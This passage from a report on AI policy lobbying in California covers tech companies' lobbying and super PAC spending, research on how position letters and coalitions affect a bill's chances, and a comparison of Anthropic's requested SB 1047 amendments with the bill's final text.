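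Google also reported paying CalChamber almost $100,000 and TechNet $2,500 for lobbying in 2025. Both groups opposed AB 566. CalChamber would not discuss the payments, and the filings do not link them to this bill. Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year but had publicly taken a position on only one.

The petition may have achieved little. Lowenthal said his office received no signatures from it, and he learned of Google's emails from a reporter. Yet before the final vote, he delayed the bill's effective date to 2027 and added liability protection for browser companies. When asked who wanted these changes, he mentioned only "colleagues and stakeholders" and said that a bill that had already been vetoed needed some compromise. Fear of a second veto could explain the changes just as well as Google's lobbying. Newsom signed the bill that October.

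### The Chamber-drafted letter from 18 legislators

In February 2025, 18 California legislators sent the California Privacy Protection Agency a letter on the Legislature's letterhead. They criticised the agency's draft AI rules and asked it to start again. The lead signer, Democratic Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed to reporters that CalChamber had written the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025). CalChamber declined to say whether it had been involved.

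Legislators often borrow language from outside groups, and sponsors draft many of the bills that legislators introduce, but committee analyses name a bill's sponsor. The agency received this letter as an official comment from elected lawmakers, who vote on the agency's powers and budget. It would naturally have given the letter more weight than another one from a trade association.

Three months later, Irwin also signed a bipartisan letter defending the right of states to regulate AI, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office published in *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). Buffy Wicks, who chairs the Assembly Appropriations Committee, signed it too. A legislator can believe that California should write AI rules and also think that a particular agency has written bad ones, so the signers were not necessarily just doing what industry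 wanted.

### Who can read the letters

Legislators and their staff can open every position letter in the Legislature's online portal, but everyone else has to request letters bill by bill. The Legislature refused to give CalMatters direct access for its public database of bills.

Cai (2026) reports in *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options* that the Assembly generally takes three to ten days to answer a request. The Assembly privacy committee's deadline for letters falls in the week before a hearing, so someone who requests the letters just after the deadline may not get them until after the committee has voted.

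The public knows least about letters to the Appropriations committees. The Senate Appropriations Committee keeps the letters it receives but doesn't forward them to its members, and it advises organisations to send copies to each senator. Its analyses don't list a bill's supporters and opponents, so a letter such as CalChamber's on AB 1776 becomes public only if someone requests it or a signer posts it.

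AB 2063 and AB 2557, the 2026 bills to put the letters online, died in the Assembly Rules Committee without a hearing. Under AB 2063, publication would have started with the 2027–28 session, according to the California Policy Center's *AB 2063* (2026). The office of Blanca Pacheco, the committee's chair, told Cai that the portal was not built to publish thousands of letters, and that staff were studying how changing it would affect cost, privacy and accessibility.

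Those are real problems, but other states have solved them. Common Cause California, which supported AB 2557, lists ten states that publish letters, testimony or summaries of comments, including Connecticut, Hawaii, Maryland and Oregon. At a hearing, someone could have asked Pacheco's staff why California could not do the same. But publication would not have exposed Google's part in the AB 566 campaign, because Google's name was not on the petition.

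### What the companies spend on lobbying

California requires organisations that lobby to report their total spending each quarter, but not how much they spent on each bill. Nobody can therefore say from the filings what it cost to weaken a particular AI bill. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) gives these totals for 2025:

| Company | Spending on lobbying in California, 2025 |
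|---|---|
| Meta | at least $4.6 million |
| Google | more than $3.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $300,000 |
| Anthropic | more than $200,000 |
| OpenAI | more than $155,000 |

The sums cover every subject the companies lobbied on, and Andreessen Horowitz also has large investments in cryptocurrency. Meta's sum was a record for the company. Google had spent far more the year before, including $10.7 million between July and September 2024 alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). At the time, Google was also fighting a bill that would have made technology platforms pay news outlets.

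Google's 2025 filings suggest that lobbying money matters most in the second half of the year, which includes the August suspense hearings, the last floor votes and the governor's decisions. The Markup found that Google had disclosed nearly $700,000 by early September, when reports covered only the first half of the year. If that figure and the full-year total count the same things, Google spent about four fifths of the total in the second half.

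The companies in the table spent less than $9 million combined on lobbying the state, while fossil fuel companies spent almost $34 million. The more widely quoted figure of $39 million for technology's political spending in 2025 also includes spending by cryptocurrency firms, campaign contributions, and gifts made to charities at officials' request. Meta made 34 such gifts, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators of both parties.

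More lobbying money goes to Washington than to Sacramento. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than it spent in Sacramento in all of 2025. Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

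### AI super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, opposes strict state regulation. It began in August 2025 with $100 million in commitments from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, supports tighter rules and has received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections.

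By late September 2026, AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Spending was lower. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in the congressional elections at $250 million. About $170 million of that was cryptocurrency money, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI.

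Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who helped write the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Legislators in other states who were considering frontier model bills almost certainly noticed the spending and his loss.

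The networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Their advertisements often avoided AI and focused on whatever would please local voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the networks backed in the general election lost.

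Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that outside groups had spent more than $128 million on California's legislative races by October 29, up from nearly $100 million in 2024. Technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of the contributions to those groups. A company can give a legislative candidate no more than $5,900 per election directly, so large sums go to outside groups instead.

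Catherine Bracy, TechEquity's founder, argues that a company's large political fund influences legislators even if the company never spends it against them, because they worry that it might. That is plausible, but the fear can fade. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, dropped a broad AI and child safety bill under pressure from industry and the White House. He then defeated a state senator whom Leading the Future supported, and now plans to bring the bill back. Politico found that legislators increasingly see a fight with the industry as a way to win votes. In response, many industry lobbyists now ask states to pass similar laws instead of none.

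### How legislators coordinate across states

Legislators who write AI bills usually have small staffs and face lobbyists who work in many capitals at once. In 2025 Bores started a private Signal group chat so that legislators could compare notes. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* reports that the chat, called "Frontier AI Legislators", had nine members, all Democrats, from New York, Massachusetts, Illinois, Colorado, Vermont, California and Rhode Island. Bores said they had realised that lobbyists were "sometimes saying different things to different people". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan uses the chat to check whether what she hears in Sacramento matches what her colleagues hear elsewhere.

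The members also share and edit bill language, and at least once, discussion in the chat led to a change in a bill. When Bores and a fellow legislator were negotiating the RAISE Act, it had a section on outside audits that they considered too weak. Members from other states worried that lobbyists would treat that section as the most any state should require. Partly for that reason, the two removed it and saved audits for a separate bill.

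Republicans who favour state regulation work with Democrats through other channels. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat who also belongs to the Signal chat, lead a bipartisan task force on state AI policy run by the Future Caucus, a nonprofit for younger legislators. The chat shares a drawback with the industry's private lobbying, which is that the public cannot see how it influences bills. The RAISE Act's published versions show that the audit section was removed, but not that legislators from other states helped persuade its authors to remove it.

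## What research shows about lobbying, letters and a bill's chances

A bill with forty opponents may fail because they opposed it, or because it was badly written, which could also be why so many opposed it. The history of a single bill rarely shows which explanation is right, so political scientists compare thousands of bills. Few of them have studied AI bills, and the closest study of position letters covers California bills on climate, water, energy and farming.

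### Letters on California's climate bills

In *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) asked whether groups with little money for lobbying can help a bill by writing letters. They started with the 44,109 bills introduced in California from 2001 to 2020 and kept those that went to one of five policy committees and contained certain keywords. The keywords included "avocado" and "cow" as well as "drought", so some of the bills are probably only loosely connected with climate. They excluded Senate bills because the format of Senate bill analyses varied too much for software to read, which left 1,914 Assembly bills.

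The analyses of these bills yielded 15,976 pairs, each linking a bill to an organisation that had written about it. Three quarters of the letters supported the bill, and the average bill had six letters for it and two against. Quarterly lobbying reports yielded another 32,537 pairs, each linking a bill to somebody who had lobbied on it during the committee stage. A lobbying pair counts the same whether the lobbyist made one phone call or spent a month on the bill.

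Committees stopped 41 percent of the bills, while only 2 percent lost a floor vote. Cohen and colleagues count a bill as successful if it got through the committee stage, including Appropriations, so their results include the suspense file but don't measure its effect separately. The letters come only from the policy committees' analyses.

### How the diversity index works

Cohen and colleagues expected letters to help more when they came from different kinds of groups. A legislator learns little from a tenth environmental group, but a farm bureau and an environmental group on the same side suggest that a bill has wide support. To measure this, the team sorted organisations by form (business, citizen group, union and so on) and by subject (agriculture, health, education and so on), which produced 44 types. They then gave each bill a score:

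index = ln(N + 1) × √(S + 1)

N is the "effective number" of types among the supporters, which equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each type's share of the letters. S is the number of supporters that are not major lobbyists. A major lobbyist is an organisation that lobbied on at least the median number of bills in the previous session. A bill with no letters of support scores 0.

Suppose a bill has ten letters of support, six from oil and gas companies and one from each of four other types of group. The shares are 0.6 for oil and gas and 0.1 for each of the others. Their squares add up to 0.40, so N is 2.5. Although the list has five types, oil and gas companies sent most of the letters, so it counts as about as varied as two and a half equal types. If none of the ten letters comes from a major lobbyist, the index is ln(3.5) × √11, or about 4.2.

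With all other variables at their averages, a bill with an index of 0 has about a 52 percent chance of getting out of committee in the model, and a bill with an index of 7 has about an 84 percent chance. Those scores are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample. Each extra point multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.25, based on the model's coefficient of about 0.227.

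| Letters of support, none from major lobbyists | N | Index | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 52% |
| 10, all from one type of group | 1 | 2.3 | 65% |
| 10, split 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 74% |
| 10, two from each of five types | 5 | 5.9 | 81% |
| 101, all from one type of group | 1 | 7.0 | 84% |
| 10, each from a different type | 10 | 8.0 | 87% |

In this model, ten letters from ten types of group count for slightly more than a hundred letters from one type. AB 1124, on energy efficiency for low-income households, scored 7 with 51 supporters who were not major lobbyists, almost all from one or two types of group. AB 2909, which exempted small poultry farms from inspections, reached the same score with only 23 letters because they came from a wider mix.

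Each letter from a major lobbyist separately multiplies a bill's odds by about 1.2. Small groups' letters seem to matter most when no major lobbyist writes in support. In that case, moving the index from 0 to 7 raises the predicted chance from 42 to 86 percent. When ten or more major lobbyists write in support, the index makes no difference.

The result changed little when Cohen and colleagues removed each of the 1,914 bills in turn, accounted for which of 61 staff members had written the analysis, and looked separately at bills that went to only one policy committee. Individual bills can still be exceptions. AB 958, which proposed a programme to bring organic food into schools, died in committee despite 138 letters of support.

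One of the checks is a reason to trust the exact numbers less. When the team measured variety by itself and controlled separately for the number of letters, the predicted chance rose from 40 percent to over 99 percent. No committee is that predictable, so the model probably exaggerates at the extremes, though the direction of the effect may be right.

### Why lobbying seems to kill bills

In the same model, each additional instance of lobbying lowers a bill's odds of reaching the floor by about 11 percent. The average bill had 17 instances, which together cut its odds to about a seventh of what they would be without lobbying. At 50 instances, the predicted chance is close to zero.

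California's lobbying reports don't record positions, so the count combines a bill's supporters and opponents, and the finding doesn't show that a union harms its own bill by lobbying for it. To address this, Cohen and colleagues compared the kinds of organisation that lobbied on each bill with the kinds that wrote letters in support. The two groups usually looked different, so the researchers inferred that supportive lobbying was not distorting the results. This is fairly weak evidence, because two businesses can be on opposite sides of a bill and a business can side with a citizen group.

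A bigger problem is that the team counted lobbying over different periods for successful and failed bills. For a bill that got out of committee, they counted only the reports that lobbyists had certainly filed before it left. For a bill that failed, they counted every report in the session. For example, two bills might each attract 15 organisations that lobby from January to March and again from April to June. One bill leaves committee in May, and the other never does. Because lobbyists file quarterly, their second reports arrive after the successful bill has left. The team would therefore count 15 reports for the successful bill and 30 for the failed one, although the lobbying was identical.

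The rule excluded about 58,000 of the 90,631 instances in the sample, apparently all of them on bills that succeeded. Much of this was lobbying at later stages, which the team was right to exclude, but some must have happened in the last weeks before a committee decided, when lobbyists are busiest. At least part of the link between lobbying and failure is therefore an artefact of the rule.

The distortion can also affect the finding on letters. A prominent bill tends to attract both letters and lobbyists. If the data understate lobbying on successful bills, then a successful bill with the same recorded lobbying as a failed one actually had more people working on it, and probably more letters too. Letters would then appear to help even if they had no effect. Counting the lobbying on every bill up to the same date would show how much of the rise from 52 to 84 percent remains.

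Letters and success could be linked for two other reasons, even if letters don't help bills pass. First, staff write a bill analysis for a hearing, so a bill that a chair refuses to schedule has no published list of supporters. If the sample includes such bills, they score 0 on the index and count as failures, but the missing letters didn't cause the failure. Second, a bill's sponsor usually gathers the letters, and the model doesn't control for whether an outside group sponsored the bill, only for the author's party, leadership post and committee seats. KQED's older count found that sponsored bills became law far more often than others. A competent sponsor also drafts the bill carefully and negotiates with its opponents, and both may matter more than the letters.

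### The number and variety of supporters on other bills

California's bill analyses from 1997 to 2018 allow a broader test because they cover 33,176 bills from both chambers and on every subject. Here, a bill succeeds if it passes the whole Legislature, and a "coalition" is all the groups on one side of a bill, whether or not they coordinated.

Variety is also calculated from squared shares, as 1 minus their sum. The ten letters split 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 score 0.6. A coalition made up of one type of group scores 0, and an extremely varied one scores nearly 1. Size is the number of supporters minus the number of opponents.

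Bills with larger and more varied support passed more often, but the differences were smaller than in the climate study. On a variety scale from 0 to 1, bills at the top had 20 to 25 percent better odds of passing than bills at the bottom. For a bill with a 50 percent chance of passing, that would mean a rise to about 55 percent. Each additional supporter was associated with 1 to 3 percent better odds. Coalitions that were both very large and very varied gained less than the two effects combined would predict, perhaps because only the most contested bills attract such broad support.

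These estimates are probably the safer guide for bills in general, because they rest on a much larger sample and separate bills that had no supporters from bills whose supporters were all alike. But they do not prove that supporters cause bills to pass. Groups may join a coalition because a bill looks likely to succeed, or because it is in trouble.

Since size here means supporters minus opponents, the same figures give a rough estimate for long lists of opponents. Each additional opponent is associated with 1 to 3 percent lower odds of success, so forty would reduce an even chance to about 23 to 40 percent. But this unrealistically assumes that the fortieth opponent matters as much as the first, and a neighbourhood association as much as CalChamber. If thirty of the forty only added a logo to somebody else's letter, their combined effect is presumably much closer to that of ten opponents.

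Groups with a history of working together may be more persuasive. The evidence comes mainly from about 1,785 organisations that represent racial minorities, which tend to join larger and more varied coalitions than other groups. In the full sample, their bills gained less from a coalition that was both large and varied than other bills did. Among the quarter of bills whose supporters had most often been on the same side before, this disadvantage was no longer statistically significant, and variety predicted success better than size did.

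That is suggestive, but any disadvantage is harder to detect in a smaller sample. For those bills, the estimated odds ratio for the combination of size, variety and a minority group's presence was still 0.688 (1 would mean no disadvantage).

Two police reform bills from 2019–20 illustrate the idea. AB 392 passed with more than 200 supporting organisations of eight types, and SB 731 failed with 66 of six types. Asian Americans Advancing Justice supported both. It had previously taken the same side as AB 392's main union supporter 27 times and SB 731's 13 times. But AB 392 also had three times as many supporters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of coalition size.

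In the same records, bills that minority organisations supported passed about 66 percent of the time, roughly the same rate as bills that businesses supported. When minority organisations opposed a bill, it failed about 59 percent of the time. These rates are a poor measure of power because groups choose which bills to support or oppose, and an organisation that opposes only bills that would fail anyway will have a high success rate.

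### Opposition and the committee agenda

Opposition is easier to study in some other states, where lobbyists must report which side they are on. Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) gives Montana, Colorado, Nebraska, Wisconsin and Idaho as examples. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) uses the reports from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which cover more than 26,000 bills. Because the reports include bills that never advanced, the study avoids a common weakness of lobbying research, which tends to cover only famous fights that reached a late stage.

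In research summarised by Cohen and colleagues, lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, especially when the lobbying was against it. A bill was less likely to get through committee if at least half of the lobbyists working on it were opposed, even when others supported it.

Butler and Miller then tested two explanations. Lobbyists might persuade more committee members to vote no, or they might influence which bills come up for a decision. The data supported the second explanation, since lobbying strongly predicted which bills made it onto the agenda but not how committee members voted.

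This matches the way bills die in California, where "no" votes are rare and chairs decide what to schedule. It also suggests that roll-call votes are the wrong place to look for the influence of money. But a chair who shelves a bill that CalChamber opposes might have shelved it without hearing from CalChamber, since chairs and opponents may dislike the same bills.

An experiment can rule out that kind of coincidence by randomly choosing which legislators a lobbyist approaches. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists offered policy expertise, which had no detectable effect. Other experiments give mixed results. A phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have persuaded some. Lobbyists changed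 a legislator's position by taking a member of the legislator's staff to dinner, but not by meeting the staff member in the capitol.

The experiments by Camp and colleagues tested whether information persuades legislators, not whether campaign spending, a veto threat or a private request to a chair affects a bill. An experiment on chairs would also be nearly impossible, because each chamber has only one Appropriations chair and so there would be no control group. The null results are compatible with Butler and Miller's finding, because a lobbyist who can keep a bill off the agenda doesn't need to change anyone's mind about it.

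Lorenz (2020), which Cohen and colleagues build on, studied more than 4,700 congressional bills from 2005 to 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from different industries and causes. Large coalitions of similar groups had no such advantage, and neither did coalitions that gave a lot of money to campaigns. The explanation is that committees have little time and prefer bills that can survive the later stages, and a varied coalition suggests that a bill can.

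The positions in that research came from a nonprofit that tracked only about a fifth of the bills in Congress and tended to choose prominent ones. The evidence also conflicts on whether the number of groups supporting a bill is related to its chances. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of nearly 100,000 letters between members of Congress that found bills with more interest group endorsements were more likely to pass.

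The link with the variety of a bill's supporters was stronger when the parties split control of the government. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz argues that divided control changes the kind of support a bill needs. California has had Democratic governors and Democratic majorities for over a decade, so a chair there has less reason to worry about whether a bill can win over Republicans and might pay less attention to how varied its supporters are. But Newsom has vetoed enough Democratic AI bills that a chair still has to guess which ones he will sign.

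### Studies of AI bills

The largest study of state AI bills, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, analysed 1,419 bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. It used a two-stage model to estimate what gets a bill to a floor vote, and then what gets a bill enacted once it has reached one. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote. Alignment between the parties mattered most for enactment.

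The finding on committees fits everything above, but its cause is uncertain. Opponents may concentrate their efforts on specialist committees. Or leaders may send bills that impose real duties to specialist committees and bills that create study groups elsewhere, in which case the type of bill explains the result.

In a smaller analysis of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2024, bills passed more often when their author was aligned with the governor, while the author's party by itself made little difference. The importance of party may be changing, however. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, traces how early AI policymaking in the states lost its bipartisan character, so an average over the whole period may not accurately describe either its beginning or its end.

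*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) covers 386 bills as they stood in October 2025. Of the 114 bills in its "responsible governance" category, 44 (38.6 percent) had passed. These bills mostly concern how governments organise their own work, and few people object to them. The share was 15.5 percent for bills on transparency and trust, and lower still for bills that protect individuals.

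The authors also looked for combinations of state characteristics that were associated with success or failure. Bills often failed in rich states with Democratic-leaning voters, a description that fits California. The authors speculate that technology companies may have persuaded legislators there to slow the bills down, but they did not measure lobbying.

Denford and colleagues found that states with a stronger business environment had fewer failed AI bills. They suggest that companies' experts help legislators write better bills. That may be true, but the pattern would look the same if companies had weakened the bills until they no longer needed to stop them.

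*Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation* separates consumer protection bills from economic development bills and examines how individual legislators voted on each. The distinction is useful, but roll-call votes leave out bills that never came to a vote.

The findings of all these studies depend on what counts as an AI bill. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* counts 1,116 state bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 became law. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), using figures from the tracking firm MultiState, reports 1,136 bills and 136 laws for 2025 alone. The UC Davis count excludes bills that did not really affect AI, which probably explains most of the difference.

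Only 26 of those 136 laws directly regulated AI companies. A factor that helps a legislature pass the other 110 may not help it pass a safety rule, so a model that combines all the AI laws will mostly describe the ones that are easier to pass. Congress, by contrast, provides few outcomes to study. *From Proposals to Enactment* found that only 4.23 percent of federal AI bills reached any final outcome.

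### Applying the results to AI bills

The finding most likely to apply to state AI bills is that opposition works by keeping legislators from deciding on a bill. It is based on bills on every subject in three states, and it matches CalMatters' count in California. Varied support probably helps AI bills too, but how much is unknown.

Cohen and colleagues put technology companies in the same category as shops, restaurants, estate agents and chambers of commerce, so TechNet, NetChoice, CCIA and CalChamber would together count as one type of group. CalChamber's 2026 letter against the COMPETE Act shows how a coalition can include more types. One signer each from the hospitals, kidney clinics, grocers, estate agents, dairy producers and farmers would make three types (health, general business and agriculture) with two signers each, and N would be 3. The index measures support, so nobody knows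 whether variety among opponents has the opposite effect, though the organisers of coalition letters evidently think it helps them.

AI bills often have a more varied list of supporters than opponents, including unions, children's groups, consumer groups and safety organisations. But the climate results may overstate the supporters' chances. Cohen and colleagues point out that environmental groups have enjoyed favourable policy in California for decades, and AI safety groups have had no time to build a similar position.

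The measures of variety also assume that each listed group decided its position independently. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other. Each group may well have decided on its own that Nebraska was promising, but a legislator who counts them as two separate signs of support could be counting one campaign twice. The same applies to trade associations with a common funder, such as Google.

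A more basic limit is that nearly all this research measures only whether a bill passed, not how lobbying changed it. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* describes "constructive lobbying", in which a lobbyist offers to help a legislator with a bill in return for changes to it. The lobbyist seems more trustworthy than one who opposes the bill outright, and gets a version the client can accept.

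Statistics on passage can be misleading about such a deal. CalChamber, for example, moved to neutral on SB 1168 once the bill had lost its data centre surcharge. Losing the surcharge both removed an opponent and made the bill easier to pass. If a bill like that passes, though, a researcher counts one more success without business opposition, which looks like evidence that bills do better when business doesn't oppose them. Colorado's lobbying reports would help a little, because Reinvent Albany notes that clients there can report that they are "amending" a bill, as well as supporting, opposing or monitoring it, though they don't have to report what they want to change.

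Committee studies also leave out the governor's decision to sign or veto, which matters for AI bills. PYMNTS describes governors as the industry's remaining backstop, at least until recently. A company that expects a veto has less reason to fight a bill in committee, so weak opposition there could mean that companies accept the bill or that they expect the governor to veto it.

There are too few AI bills to repeat these studies on them alone. If varied support raises a bill's chance from 50 to 55 percent, as the broader California data suggest, a simple comparison would need about 1,560 bills in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is over 3,100 bills, more than twice as many as Khan and colleagues found in all 50 states in a decade. For AI bills, it is more informative to check whether the changes an opponent requested in a letter appear in the next version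 of the text.

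## SB 1047: California's 2024 frontier model safety bill

SB 1047 is one of the few AI bills for which anyone can compare the changes a company requested with the changes it got. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024 to reduce the risk that the most capable AI models would cause a catastrophe. In July, Anthropic sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter listing the changes it wanted. The committee released an amended bill about three weeks later. The Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

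The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (now Encode) sponsored SB 1047. According to LegiScan's *Votes*, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7 to 0 in May to place the bill on the suspense file and 5 to 0 ten days later to release it. The full Senate then passed it 32 to 1.

### What the bill required of developers

The bill applied to "covered models". In an early version that Wiener presented at a committee hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, these were models trained with 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) or models of similar capability. By June, a new model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that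 computing power. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, took over responsibility for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other harms of similar severity also qualified. A developer could not release a model if an unreasonable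 risk of such harm remained.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance, accredited auditors, received yearly certifications from developers, and charged developers fees to cover its costs. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to it. The attorney general could have sought fines of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, or 30 percent for repeated violations. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to check the identity of their largest customers, and provided for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

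The privacy committee made the bill stricter in June. An earlier version let developers exempt a model by certifying, before training it, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee responded by removing the exemption, so the bill applied to every covered model. It also required outside audits starting in 2028, and passed the bill 8 to 0.

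### Anthropic's letter to the Appropriations chair

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks that it would support the bill if the committee made all the changes Anthropic proposed, but might not if the committee made only some of them. It agreed that frontier developers should have safety protocols and be honest about them. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state penalise a company for an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong.

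Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities in it when first applying it to a product. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models might therefore require the wrong things. Anthropic proposed that companies write and publish their own protocols, and that the state mostly enforce honesty about them. If a defect in a developer's protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic said that AI developers were different from laptop makers, whom courts don't blame for a terrorist's plans, because developers could train their models to refuse.

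This would have given companies room to learn, but it relied heavily on the threat of lawsuits after a disaster. A company that had contributed to mass deaths might not have enough money to pay the damages. Anthropic wrote that sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but that choice would also have put the public at risk.

### The text before and after the committee

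At the suspense hearing on August 15, Wicks announced the results for 315 bills. She gave SB 1047 two short sentences, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). The bill passed with "author's amendments" that changed reporting and auditing and narrowed CalCompute. She did not mention that the amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division or limited the state's power to seek fines.

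The table compares the bill as it stood in June and July with the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The Assembly amended the bill again on August 22, so the committee may not have made every change.

| Subject | June and July 2024 | Final text | What Anthropic requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; the Government Operations Agency writes rules and a nine-member board approves them | Abolish the division |
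| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | A reasonable care test that considers the protocol's quality |
| Yearly report | Certification to the division | Statement to the attorney general, with no mention of perjury | Remove perjury and criminal penalties |
| Fines before any harm | Allowed | Only for an imminent threat to public safety | Sharply limit enforcement before harm |
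| Safety protocol | Filed with the division | Published with redactions | Publish with redactions |
| Audits | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit and published report, from 2026 | Nothing specific |
| Uniform prices for computing and models | Required | Removed | Remove |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Required | Required | Remove |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
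| Whistleblower rules for contractors | Included | Included | Remove |

The final text changed the developer's central duty from providing "reasonable assurance" to taking "reasonable care." Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence law, under which a court asks what a careful developer would have done. Reasonable assurance arguably demanded more, because a developer could be as careful as its competitors and still be unable to give it. The final text also required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Anthropic had asked for something like this, but the June version already directed the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions with nearly the same factors.

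The final text was surprisingly weak on false statements. Dropping the references to perjury satisfied both Anthropic and CalChamber, whose coalition had complained in June of "potential criminal liability". The bill banned false or misleading statements about a safety protocol only if they violated another state law, and it set no fine of its own for a false statement that led to no harm or imminent threat. Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to act against such statements before anyone was hurt, so this provision may have been weaker than the company's own proposal.

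The attorney general could still ask a court at any time to order a developer to comply with any part of the bill. Fines were possible only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Their size now depended on the cost of the computing power used in training. If that cost was $100 million, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages.

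Under the changes, audits would start two years earlier, but a developer would no longer need an auditor's certificate to release a model. It would only have to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, and could ignore the recommendations.

### Which changes saved the state money

Committee staff put the bill's cost at up to $10 million a year, according to California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate*. Cutting the division from the bill saved the cost of staffing a new agency and accrediting auditors. The CalCompute amendments also saved money. Instead of planning and setting up the cluster, the state would only convene a group to draft a framework for it, and only if a future budget funded the work.

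Abolishing the division probably saved less than it appears. Developers' fees would have covered the division's costs, and the final text contains no such fees. The Government Operations Agency would still have had to issue regulations every year on audits and the computing thresholds, at taxpayers' expense.

Most of the other changes saved the state little or nothing. Courts apply the standard of care, so replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" would not have spared any agency much work. Companies would have borne the cost of uniform pricing. Limiting fines might have saved the attorney general's lawyers some time, but it would also have reduced the income from fines.

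Cost is therefore a poor explanation for the amendments as a whole. It could explain the abolition of the division, but Anthropic had requested that too, arguing that the division would have vague powers over a field it did not understand. Wiener did not describe the amendments as savings, and *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes him as saying that they addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry".

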